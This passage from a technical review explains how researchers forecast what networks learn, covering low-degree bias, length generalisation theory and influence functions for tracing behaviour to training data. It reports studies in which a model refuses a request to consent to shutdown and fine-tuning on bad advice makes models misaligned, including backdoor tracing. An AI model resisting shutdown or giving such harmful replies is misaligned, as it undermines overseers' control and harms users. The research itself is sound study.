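*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies functions whose inputs are all 1 or −1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. Suppose the correct function is x₀x₁, and the training data omit every case in which both inputs are −1. The function x₀ + x₁ − 1 has a lower degree and fits the remaining cases equally well.

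| x₀ | x₁ | x₀x₁ | x₀ + x₁ − 1 | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | No |

Abbe and colleagues predict that a network will learn the min-degree interpolator, the function that fits the training data while putting as little weight as possible on high-degree products. Here, the network would output about −3 on the case missing from the training data, where the correct answer is 1.

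The same reasoning applies to a majority vote among three people if the first two never both vote −1 in the training data. The min-degree interpolator is then ½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃). If the first two both vote −1 and the third votes 1, the interpolator outputs 1, so the model predicts the wrong winner.

One of their proofs concerns random features models, two-layer networks in which only the output weights are trained. With d inputs, the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs in a typical random feature is about 1/dᵏ, so building that product requires output weights whose squares add up to about dᵏ. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared output weights, so it uses products of fewer inputs wherever those fit the training data. The proof assumes a suitable activation function, an unlimited number of random features, and a target that depends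 on only a few of a very large number of inputs. They also proved versions for two kinds of linear network that start from small weights.

In transformers where every position can attend to every other, the learned coefficients, averaged over ten training runs, were close to the forecast for all three functions tested, each of which had 15 inputs. Ordinary feedforward networks matched the forecast less closely and kept some of the high-degree product.

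The forecast is less reliable for transformers with causal attention, where each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, as in most language models. Abbe and colleagues trained some of these on x₀x₁ with x₀ fixed at 1, so the forecast was x₁ alone. Without position codes, which mark each input's place in the sequence, the models learned 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ on average. When x₀ changes to −1, this gives −0.1x₁, while the forecast gives x₁ and the correct answer is −x₁. Adding position codes reduced the coefficient of x₀x₁ from 0.55 to 0.17. For most other choices of the two inputs, the forecast held even without the codes.

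*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) reports another exception. Transformers trained on a logical AND of all their inputs did not learn the min-degree interpolator. Abbe and colleagues consider this a boundary case, because every input mattered. In their own tests on a product of four inputs, transformers nearly recovered the correct function when there were no other inputs, but moved quickly to the low-degree one when the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs.

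### Which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs

A model length-generalises if it learns a task from short inputs and then performs it correctly on longer ones. The preference for low-degree functions helps explain some failures to do this. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the min-degree interpolator does not depend on any input that never varied in training. The interpolator therefore fails if the correct function depends on such an input, which can happen when longer problems use new positions.

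Zhou and colleagues proposed a different rule, based on a programming language called RASP-L, whose operations a transformer can easily perform. They conjectured that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. It should therefore work on inputs longer than those it was trained on if a short program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs.

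Researchers trained a transformer to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. In their other tests too, transformers did well on longer sequences for tasks for which the researchers could write a short program, and poorly on the rest, including parity and ordinary addition. The researchers then changed the format of those two tasks so that short programs existed, and newly trained transformers did well on longer sequences of both. The existence of a short program therefore correctly predicted the effect of changing the training data.

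RASP-L has no complete formal definition, however, so a forecaster who can't find a program can't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses C-RASP, a related language with a formal definition. C-RASP programs count the positions so far that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. Both bracket rules can be written in C-RASP, because a program can subtract one count from another to get the running height, then count the positions where the height is below zero. The theory therefore gives reason to expect that either rule, if learned, would extend to longer strings, but it doesn't determine which one a model will learn from data that fit both.

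Huang and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised procedure for choosing transformers. For each length n, the procedure selects a transformer that is correct on every input of length up to n/2 and keeps a complexity penalty close to its minimum. The penalty covers the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the selected transformer is also correct on every input of length up to n. This is because the penalty stays bounded as n grows, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, so training inputs of that length rule it out.

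The researchers also proved that some tasks, including parity and copying arbitrary strings, have no C-RASP program. Copying fails because the models in the theorem can carry only a limited summary from the first half of a string to the second. Each doubling of the string's length adds a fixed number of bits to the summary but doubles the number of symbols to copy. Without a C-RASP program, a transformer isn't guaranteed to work at twice its training length, though this doesn't strictly prove that it will fail.

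To test the theory, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four had none. The transformers generalized to longer inputs only on the tasks with programs. This pattern also held at lengths 101 to 150, which are the clean test because the researchers had adjusted the training settings using inputs of length up to 100.

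The theorem doesn't give the training length at which a model starts to handle longer inputs correctly. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can compute a general limit on this length for C-RASP. The paper also discusses an apparent counterexample to the theorem, parity for strings that contain at most k copies of the letter "a". This task has a C-RASP program for every k, but in experiments transformers failed to generalise to longer strings at values such as k = 50.

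Their explanation is that the program for this task gets longer as k grows. For a restricted version of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in the program's length, which for restricted parity means exponential in k. Checking only whether a string has more than k copies of "a" takes a much shorter program, and the upper bound on the examples needed grows only polynomially with k. In their experiments, transformers generalised much better on this second task. Because these are upper bounds, they are consistent with the failure on parity but don't prove that so many examples are necessary.

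*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends the theory with C*-RASP, which gives a similar guarantee when the vocabulary grows along with the length, again under idealised learning. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers generalise better to longer inputs when they repeat the same layers, with more repeats for harder problems. Parity, copying and addition can all be solved this way, so a forecast that a standard transformer will fail on them may not hold for a looped one.

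### What a forecaster must already know

Most of these forecasts start from a correct function that someone can write down. Abbe and colleagues expand it into products, Canatar and colleagues divide it into patterns, and Huang and colleagues look for a program that computes it. The tasks are simple enough for the function to be written down. Each theorem applies to a known and usually idealised architecture.

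A developer who fine-tunes a language model on bad career advice has no such function to start from, because nobody can write a formula for the right answer to every medical question. The drift towards a constant is easier to apply, because the constant depends only on the training answers and the loss. But a forecaster could not have foreseen that speckled photographs would raise the age estimates without knowing what that particular network had learned about wrinkles.

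## Estimating which training examples drive a behaviour

A forecaster who can't write down the right answers can start instead from a trained model and its training data. Influence functions estimate how slightly reweighting one training example would change the model. Statisticians devised them for simple models whose training always ends at the same minimum, and researchers still disagree about how well they work for neural networks.

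### Upweighting one example

Let ℓₘ(w) be the loss on training example m, and L(w) the average loss over all n examples. Training ends at the weights w* where L is lowest. To find out how much example m matters, add a small extra weight ε to its loss and minimise

L(w) + ε ℓₘ(w)

The best weights now depend on ε. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's share of the average, which has the same effect as deleting it. At the new minimum the slopes are zero, so, writing ∇ for the gradient,

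∇L(w) + ε ∇ℓₘ(w) = 0

As ε moves away from zero, the weights have to move so that this stays true. If they move at the rate dw/dε, the first term changes at the rate H dw/dε, because the Hessian H records how the slopes of L change with the weights. The second term changes at the rate ∇ℓₘ(w*). The two changes must cancel, which gives

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(w*)

Multiplying by H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, divides the movement in each direction by the curvature in that direction. The weights therefore move farther in directions where the loss is flatter.

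The formula can be worked by hand for the mean of three numbers, 1, 2 and 6. Let the model be a single weight w, with loss ½(w − x)² on each number x. The average loss is lowest at the mean, w = 3, and its curvature is 1. The gradient for 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so dw/dε is 3. Deleting 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that w will fall by 1, to 2. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

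| Number deleted | Gradient at w = 3 | Predicted new mean | True new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.67 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | −3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and deleting one of the three numbers is a large change. The formula assumes that the curvature stays at 1, but each number contributes a third of the curvature, so deleting one reduces it to 2/3. As a result, w moves 1.5 times as far as predicted.

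Deleting k of n numbers always moves their mean n/(n − k) times as far as the formula predicts. Deleting one number in a hundred moves it about 1% further than predicted, and deleting half moves it twice as far as predicted. The predictions in the table are still in the right order, so they would get a perfect score on a rank-based measure such as the linear datamodeling score.

### Turning a behaviour into a gradient

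Forecasters want to know what happens to behaviour, so they express the behaviour as a number f(w) that changes smoothly with the weights. The gradient ∇f gives the effect of moving each weight. Combining it with the previous result gives the influence of example m on the behaviour:

df/dε = −∇f(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ(w*)

If the influence is positive, more weight on the example should raise f and deleting the example should lower it.

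A count of harmful answers can't be used directly as f because it changes in jumps. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses the log-probability that a model gives a particular reply to a particular prompt. In one query, the prompt is a request for an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the reply is a refusal.

This choice makes f depend on one specific wording, so new training data might make the model more likely to refuse in different words without changing f. Averaging over many prompts and replies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

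### Making the calculation affordable

A language model's full Hessian is infeasible to compute, so researchers replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, obtained by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near their trained values. They add a small constant λ, called the damping, to the curvature in every direction so that none is zero. For each behaviour, they multiply the inverse of this damped matrix by ∇f once and compare the result with the gradient of every training example.

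Older methods approximate the product of the inverse and the gradient iteratively. This can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) is much faster because it assumes a simple structure for G.

EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, the gradient for one weight is the product of the incoming activation and the error signal coming back from the output. If activations and error signals are statistically independent, the layer's curvature matrix can be computed from two small matrices, one for the activations and one for the error signals.

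A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. EK-FAC takes a million directions from these matrices, then corrects the estimate by using the data to measure the curvature along each one.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous largest had 300 million. They calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and treated the attention weights as fixed, so they would miss any influence that passes through attention. The Gauss–Newton matrix also can't represent learning that requires several layers to change together, such as the formation of a new circuit.

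Computing the training gradients is also expensive. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and a naive method would repeat it for every query. They tried keeping only the 10,000 training sequences whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's, but this misses sequences related only in meaning. They also compressed the query gradients so that dozens of queries could share one pass through the data. Even then, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

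Gradient similarity needs less compute because it drops the inverse Hessian and scores each example by the dot product of its gradient with ∇f. The score therefore doesn't correct for curvature, so it no longer emphasises flat directions, in which the weights would move furthest.

Random projection compresses each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, so that researchers can store millions of gradients. Park and colleagues' attribution method TRAK uses random projection and averages over several trained models. Dot products between the compressed gradients approximate those between the originals. With 10,000 numbers per compressed gradient, the typical error is about 1% of the product of the two gradients' norms. But if most training examples are almost unrelated to the query, the true dot products between their gradients and the query's may be smaller than this error.

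### What the scores estimate in a real network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, so for most networks it isn't clear what the scores estimate.

The thermometer model from earlier shows what can go wrong. Its loss is (a + b − 1)², which is flat in the direction where a rises and b falls by the same amount. Suppose training has ended at a = b = ½, and we then add an example in which the first thermometer correctly reads 1 and the second is broken and reads 0. Now only a = 1, b = 0 fits all the data. Training to convergence will therefore raise a from ½ to 1, however little weight the new example has in the loss.

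The influence formula divides by the curvature, which is zero in the flat direction, so only the damping keeps the answer finite. If the new example has weight 0.001, the formula predicts that *a* will rise by 0.05 with damping of 0.01, and by 5 with damping of 0.0001. By choosing the damping, the researcher in effect chooses the size of the predicted change in the one direction that matters when a thermometer breaks.

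Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence scores and real retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from fresh weights, but the formula describes the neighbourhood of the trained ones.
- Damping holds the weights near their old values.
- Retraining an unfinished model also gives it more training, which changes it regardless of the deleted example.
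- The formula follows a straight line instead of the true response.
- The inverse Hessian is only approximate.

In neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap. The researchers concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(w) − ε ℓₘ(w) + (λ/2) ‖w − wₛ‖²

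where wₛ are the trained weights and ε is now the amount of weight taken away from example m. Dᵢ(w) measures how far the output on training example i has moved from the trained model's output. The PBRF therefore makes the model worse on example m, while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to what they were.

They tested this on MNIST digits by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the predicted change in test loss and the change under each of three procedures: retraining from the original starting weights, continuing from the trained weights, and solving for the PBRF.

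| Network | Retrained from the start | Continued from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results in the first two columns look very poor, possibly because each deletion removed only one image among thousands. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that noise between training runs can hide an effect this small.

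The last column gives only limited reassurance about forecasts. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples, but agreement with it doesn't show that a forecast will come true, because a developer who deletes data will retrain the model, not solve for the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC only against the PBRF and said they had not tested how well the PBRF reflects real training. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, also uses the PBRF, not retraining, as its standard.

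### Following an example through training

Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption of a minimum by following the effect of an example through each step of training. Suppose an example's extra weight shifts the model slightly at one step. At every later step with learning rate η, gradient descent multiplies the part of the shift that lies in a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh). If the curvature and the example's gradient g stay constant for T steps, the contributions in that direction add up to

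−g × [1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ] / h

where the superscript T is the number of steps. When T is large enough, the bracket approaches 1 and the result matches the influence formula. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, this has already happened for a curvature of 4. For a curvature of 0.001, the ordinary formula multiplies g by −1,000, while unrolling multiplies it by about −10, because the model hasn't had time to move any further. The length of training thus limits movement in flat directions, much as damping does, but the real training run determines the limit.

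Full unrolling requires the weights from every training step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces a less demanding approximation, SOURCE, which divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. In the experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved copies of the model and predicted the effects of retraining better than earlier attribution methods. It can also handle separate training stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function applied to the data from both stages together assumes that the final weights are optimal for both, but fine-tuning may have made the model worse on its pretraining data.

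*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the derivative exactly. It works backwards through the training run from the finished model, adding up how much each example's weight affected the result at each step. It fixes the initial parameters and data order, so it predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data.

To test MAGIC, the researchers deleted random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. On CIFAR-10 images, MAGIC's predicted losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes in loss well, whereas the TRAK and EK-FAC predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they deleted more of the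 data, up to 20%, as one would expect from a linear approximation.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over many training runs. Because the seed is fixed, the comparison penalises them for missing the peculiarities of a single run. MAGIC can also predict the average, but only if researchers repeat the calculation for several seeds.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so a developer testing a single change would use less compute by retraining. MAGIC is more useful for comparing many possible changes, because one query scores every training example. A behaviour averaged over hundreds of prompts needs only one query, since the average is a single number, but each additional behaviour needs its own. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many queries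 together.

MAGIC also works only if small changes in the data weights have smooth effects on the final model. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so researchers have to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

### Word order and the reversal curse

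Grosse and colleagues studied which training sequences had the most influence in order to learn how language models generalise, not to forecast the results of retraining. For the reply refusing shutdown, the most influential sequences for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene with the computer Hal and a story about a man trying to survive in a desert. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), describes this increase in abstraction with model size as perhaps the most striking trend.

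For a query stating that the first President of the United States was George Washington, the influential sequences all mentioned the office before the name, which surprised the researchers. To investigate, they wrote artificial training sequences about a fictional country and measured their influence on the query "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff".

Rewordings kept a high influence as long as the name came last, but their influence dropped sharply when it came first. Deleting the words about the presidency from these reversed sequences made no further difference, so the small remaining influence came from the name alone. The same thing happened with translation. One set of English sentences followed by Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. Reversing the order reduced this to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin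 text alone.

They suggest this happens because a transformer uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to predict the next ones. Training on a sentence that begins with "Zorald Pfaff" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but the upper layers must produce the name to complete the query.

A month later, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models that learn a fact in one order can recall it in the other. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. Given a description, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time if the training examples had put the description first, but 0.0% of the time if they had only put the name first. In the second case, the correct name was no more probable than a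 random one. Other model sizes, other training settings and larger datasets didn't help.

The influence result deserves some credit as a prediction, because Grosse and colleagues published it before the fine-tuning results and obtained it without using any. It also correctly suggested that a kind of generalisation would fail when most people would have expected it to succeed.

But it wasn't a forecast in the sense used here, because Grosse and colleagues did not state what a retrained model would do. They warned that models might still learn to generalise across word orders through processes that influence functions miss. Berglund and colleagues describe the two studies as contemporary, so their experiment wasn't designed to check the influence scores. It is also a single success, and nobody kept a list of other patterns in the scores that might have failed a similar test.

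Later work showed that the failure depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on text in both directions greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. The word-order result may therefore not apply to models trained with other methods.

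### The dispute over language models

Doubts about influence functions began with experiments on smaller networks. According to Bae and colleagues, Basu and colleagues compared influence scores with the results of retraining and called the scores "fragile". The scores' accuracy depended heavily on the network's depth and width, on weight decay, and on the choice of test example.

Li, Zhao and colleagues extended the criticism to Llama 2 and Mistral, two language models with about seven billion parameters each, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights, and tested two approximate influence functions, DataInf and LiSSA, along with plain gradient similarity. The baseline was representation similarity, which compares a model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients.

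In one experiment, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones, and each method had to trace a harmful answer from the model back to the harmful examples. When half the data were harmful, every method picked out a harmful example at least 92% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% were harmful, representation similarity succeeded 97.7% of the time, DataInf 7.3%, and the other two gradient methods less than 1%. Representation similarity also did better at matching test examples to training examples of the same class, and at finding the training examples that had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave.

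In these tests, the researchers mostly assumed that the harmful examples were the influential ones. They didn't delete the top-scoring examples and retrain to check. If harmless-looking data had caused the behaviour, finding it would have counted as an error. They did fine-tune models on only the examples that each method selected. Representation similarity selected better training sets for two of the three tasks, and all the methods did about equally well on the third. But training on a small selected subset is a much larger change than the formula is meant to predict.

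Li, Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. First, damping makes the approximate inverse Hessian so uniform that it has little effect, which would explain why the influence functions often scored about the same as gradient similarity. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, and most fundamental in their view, changes in weights don't reliably track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful data raised its rate of harmful answers by about 90 percentage points, while fine-tuning on harmless data barely changed it, yet the weights moved the same distance in both cases.

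The third reason isn't an objection to the formula, because the formula uses the direction of the movement as well as the distance. In the thermometer model, a step of a given length can change every output or none, depending on its direction. The MAGIC results on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B also suggest that the basic idea is sound, because an exact derivative predicted the effect of deleting small amounts of training data almost perfectly. The approximations that need less compute failed in the same experiment, as Li, Zhao and colleagues would have expected.

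*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that estimating these products more accurately greatly improves attribution. Its method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it over a few hundred steps. In many settings, ASTRA's predictions had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the results of retraining, and averaging scores from several models often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Good attribution required accuracy in directions of low curvature, which heavy damping suppresses.

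The critics are therefore right about the low-compute methods that most people can run on a large model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

### Rewriting influential examples

A developer can rewrite an influential example as well as delete it or give it extra weight. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction in each selected example and replaced the response. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For f, they used the average log-probability of suitable abstaining replies to 300 such questions.

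They computed EK-FAC scores for the fine-tuning data of four open models with one to seven billion parameters. For each model, they selected the examples with the highest and lowest scores, 2.5% of the data at a time. They then retrained the model with the selected examples deleted, given double weight, or rewritten either to abstain or to answer. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples.

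Influence scores are meant to predict what happens when training examples are deleted or given double weight, but both changes had weak and inconsistent effects. Some effects went in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the selected examples had large effects in the intended direction for all four models, generally larger than the effects of rewriting random examples.

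The researchers repeated the experiment on one of the models, OLMo 2 7B, this time testing refusals of harmful requests. Higher scores in the table mean safer behaviour on two sets of harmful prompts. The "top-scoring" examples are those whose original responses should encourage refusal.

| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| Top-scoring examples deleted | 0.784 | 0.825 |
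| Random examples deleted | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| Top-scoring examples given double weight | 0.779 | 0.816 |
| Random examples given double weight | 0.793 | 0.853 |
| Top-scoring examples rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 |
| Random examples rewritten to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| Top-scoring examples rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 |
| Random examples rewritten to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the top-scoring examples lowered both scores, although it should have made the model safer. Deleting them did less damage than deleting random examples. Rewriting them to comply did severe damage, but on WildJailbreak rewriting random examples did almost as much. Rewriting them to refuse had the side effect of lowering the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

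The success of the rewrites doesn't validate the original forecasts. In the abstention experiments, rewriting examples from either end of the ranking worked, so the sign of an example's score was a poor guide to what its original response had been teaching the model. Both groups contained many questions related to unanswerability, and the influence scores seem to have been useful mainly for finding relevant prompts.

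They were still better at this than an obvious alternative that Luo and colleagues also tested, which was to select the examples where the model's internal activations most strongly indicated an unanswerable question. Rewriting the responses in those examples to answer the question worked about as well, but rewriting them to abstain had much less effect, probably because many already abstained.

The influence formula can also estimate the effect of rewriting a response, since the replacement removes one gradient and adds another. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstaining responses, the scores rose, and those of the lowest-ranked examples changed sign. Bayesian influence functions, which use a local posterior instead of the inverse Hessian, also gave the new responses higher scores. The formula thus correctly predicted the direction of these rewrites' effect on the model,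 though it had failed to predict the effect of deleting or upweighting the same examples.

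## Forecasting how narrow bad data spreads

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for influence scores because the harmful replies are about subjects that the training examples hardly mention, so a method that only finds matching words or topics should do badly. The fine-tuning is also short enough for researchers to repeat it many times to check the scores.

### Deleting a fifth of the bad advice

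Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 questions about careers, each with a bad answer. In one answer, the advice to a digital strategist is to avoid courses and post on social media at random. The researchers then asked the model 44 questions, almost none of them about careers. Some were about its opinions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Others were requests for everyday advice or for help with dangers such as a pan of burning oil.

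The model answered each question ten times, and another language model scored every reply from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). Replies scoring below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's replies were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards. There were 12 copies of the model for each version of the data, so each rate comes from 5,280 replies.

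As the behaviour f in the influence formula, they used a sum over all the replies, good and bad:

f(w) = Σ (s̄ − s) log p(reply | question, w)

Here s is the reply's score and s̄ is the average score of the ten replies to the same question. Suppose a question had only three replies, scoring 8, 7 and 0. The average is 5, so the replies get weights of −3, −2 and 5. Then f rises if the model becomes more likely to give the harmful reply and less likely to give the good ones. The weights add up to zero, so anything all the replies share, such as being in English, has little effect on f.

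The researchers scored every training example with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model. For comparison, they also removed examples either at random or using the harm classifier WildGuard.

| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
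| Most harmful 20% according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful 20% according to WildGuard | About 47% |

The influence scores correctly predicted the direction of both changes. On bad automotive and educational advice, they again produced a wider gap between the two deletions than WildGuard did. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, did almost as well as EK-FAC. Example length and training loss predicted very little.

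The 45% figure depends on the judge and the cut-off. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) scored the same replies in several ways and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. These choices matter less for comparisons between versions of the data, because those all used the same judge. Paulo and colleagues also saw the same pattern with slightly different cut-offs.

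The rate also combines different behaviours. Questions about safety drew the most misaligned replies, and they resemble the training data most closely because they too ask for advice. A model that tells an untrained swimmer to go scuba diving may only be giving bad advice on a new subject. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and leaves out prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning data. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly across the eight, so a correct forecast of the overall rate does not show which behaviours will change.

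### Why the deletions had such different effects

A fall of five points is small, given that the researchers removed the 1,180 highest-scoring examples. Much of the dataset is redundant. Training on a random 5% of it (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. If a few hundred examples are enough to cause the misalignment, deleting some of the others changes little.

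The rise to almost 55% is more surprising, because the deleted examples were bad advice too. A model trained only on a low-influence 5% of the data still had a misalignment rate of about 20%, compared with up to 60% for a high-influence 5%. The same examples can raise misalignment on their own but lower it when they dilute stronger ones. An influence score estimates the effect of a small change to the full dataset, so it can capture this dilution without predicting what the example would do alone.

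Deleting examples at the two ends of the ranking also gives no information about the middle. A dataset with a few very damaging examples, a few that counteract them and thousands that are all alike could have given the same results. Paulo and colleagues therefore sorted the data by influence, divided it into tenths, and trained separate models on each tenth. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential about 20 points below. In between, the rate mostly rose with influence. WildGuard's probabilities also put the tenths in roughly the right order, but usually with smaller differences between them.

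Some of this difference comes from how well the models learned to give bad career advice. Models trained on the least influential fifth gave it slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. An example may therefore score highly partly because models learn the narrow task efficiently from it.

The influence scores carried over between types of question. For instance, when the researchers computed influence using only questions about the model's opinions, the ranking still predicted misalignment on questions about safety. Matching the type of question gave only a small advantage.

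The examples with the highest influence scores tend to be blatantly bad advice. One tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A low-scoring example recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for something advanced. A language model rated the examples for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and confidence. Influence rose moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence. Paulo and colleagues have no convincing explanation of what else makes an example influential.

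### Using another model's scores

Paulo and colleagues repeated the deletions on ten other models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, removing the most influential fifth of the data left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth. The scores therefore predict the direction of the effect in models other than OLMo, as long as they are computed separately for each model.

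The examples that matter often differ between models. The examples' scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on automotive advice, and it was negative for some pairs on career and educational advice.

When the researchers filtered OLMo's training data using another model's scores, the effect was usually smaller but did not disappear. Scores from models in the same family did not clearly work better than scores from other families. Within Qwen 2.5, scores from the 14-billion-parameter model produced half as large a gap on the 7-billion-parameter model as the smaller model's own scores did. A developer who scores the data on a small model to save compute can therefore expect a weaker forecast for a large one.

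### Scoring examples against a concept

A harmful reply has many features besides harm, and an influence function can respond to any of them. Kowal and colleagues describe a fine-tuned model that recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech law. When they grouped the training examples by topic, the groups with the most influence on this reply included legal terms, tax relief and food.

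Their alternative, Concept Influence, traces a direction inside the model instead of a reply. At each layer, a network represents a text x as a list of numbers, its activations a(x). A concept vector v is a list of the same length, chosen so that the dot product v·a(x) is high when the text expresses the concept. For the concept "evil", Kowal and colleagues used a persona vector, which researchers obtain by comparing a model's activations when its instructions tell it to be evil and when they tell it to be good. Putting v·a(x) in place of f in the influence formula gives

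score of example m = −∇(v·a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

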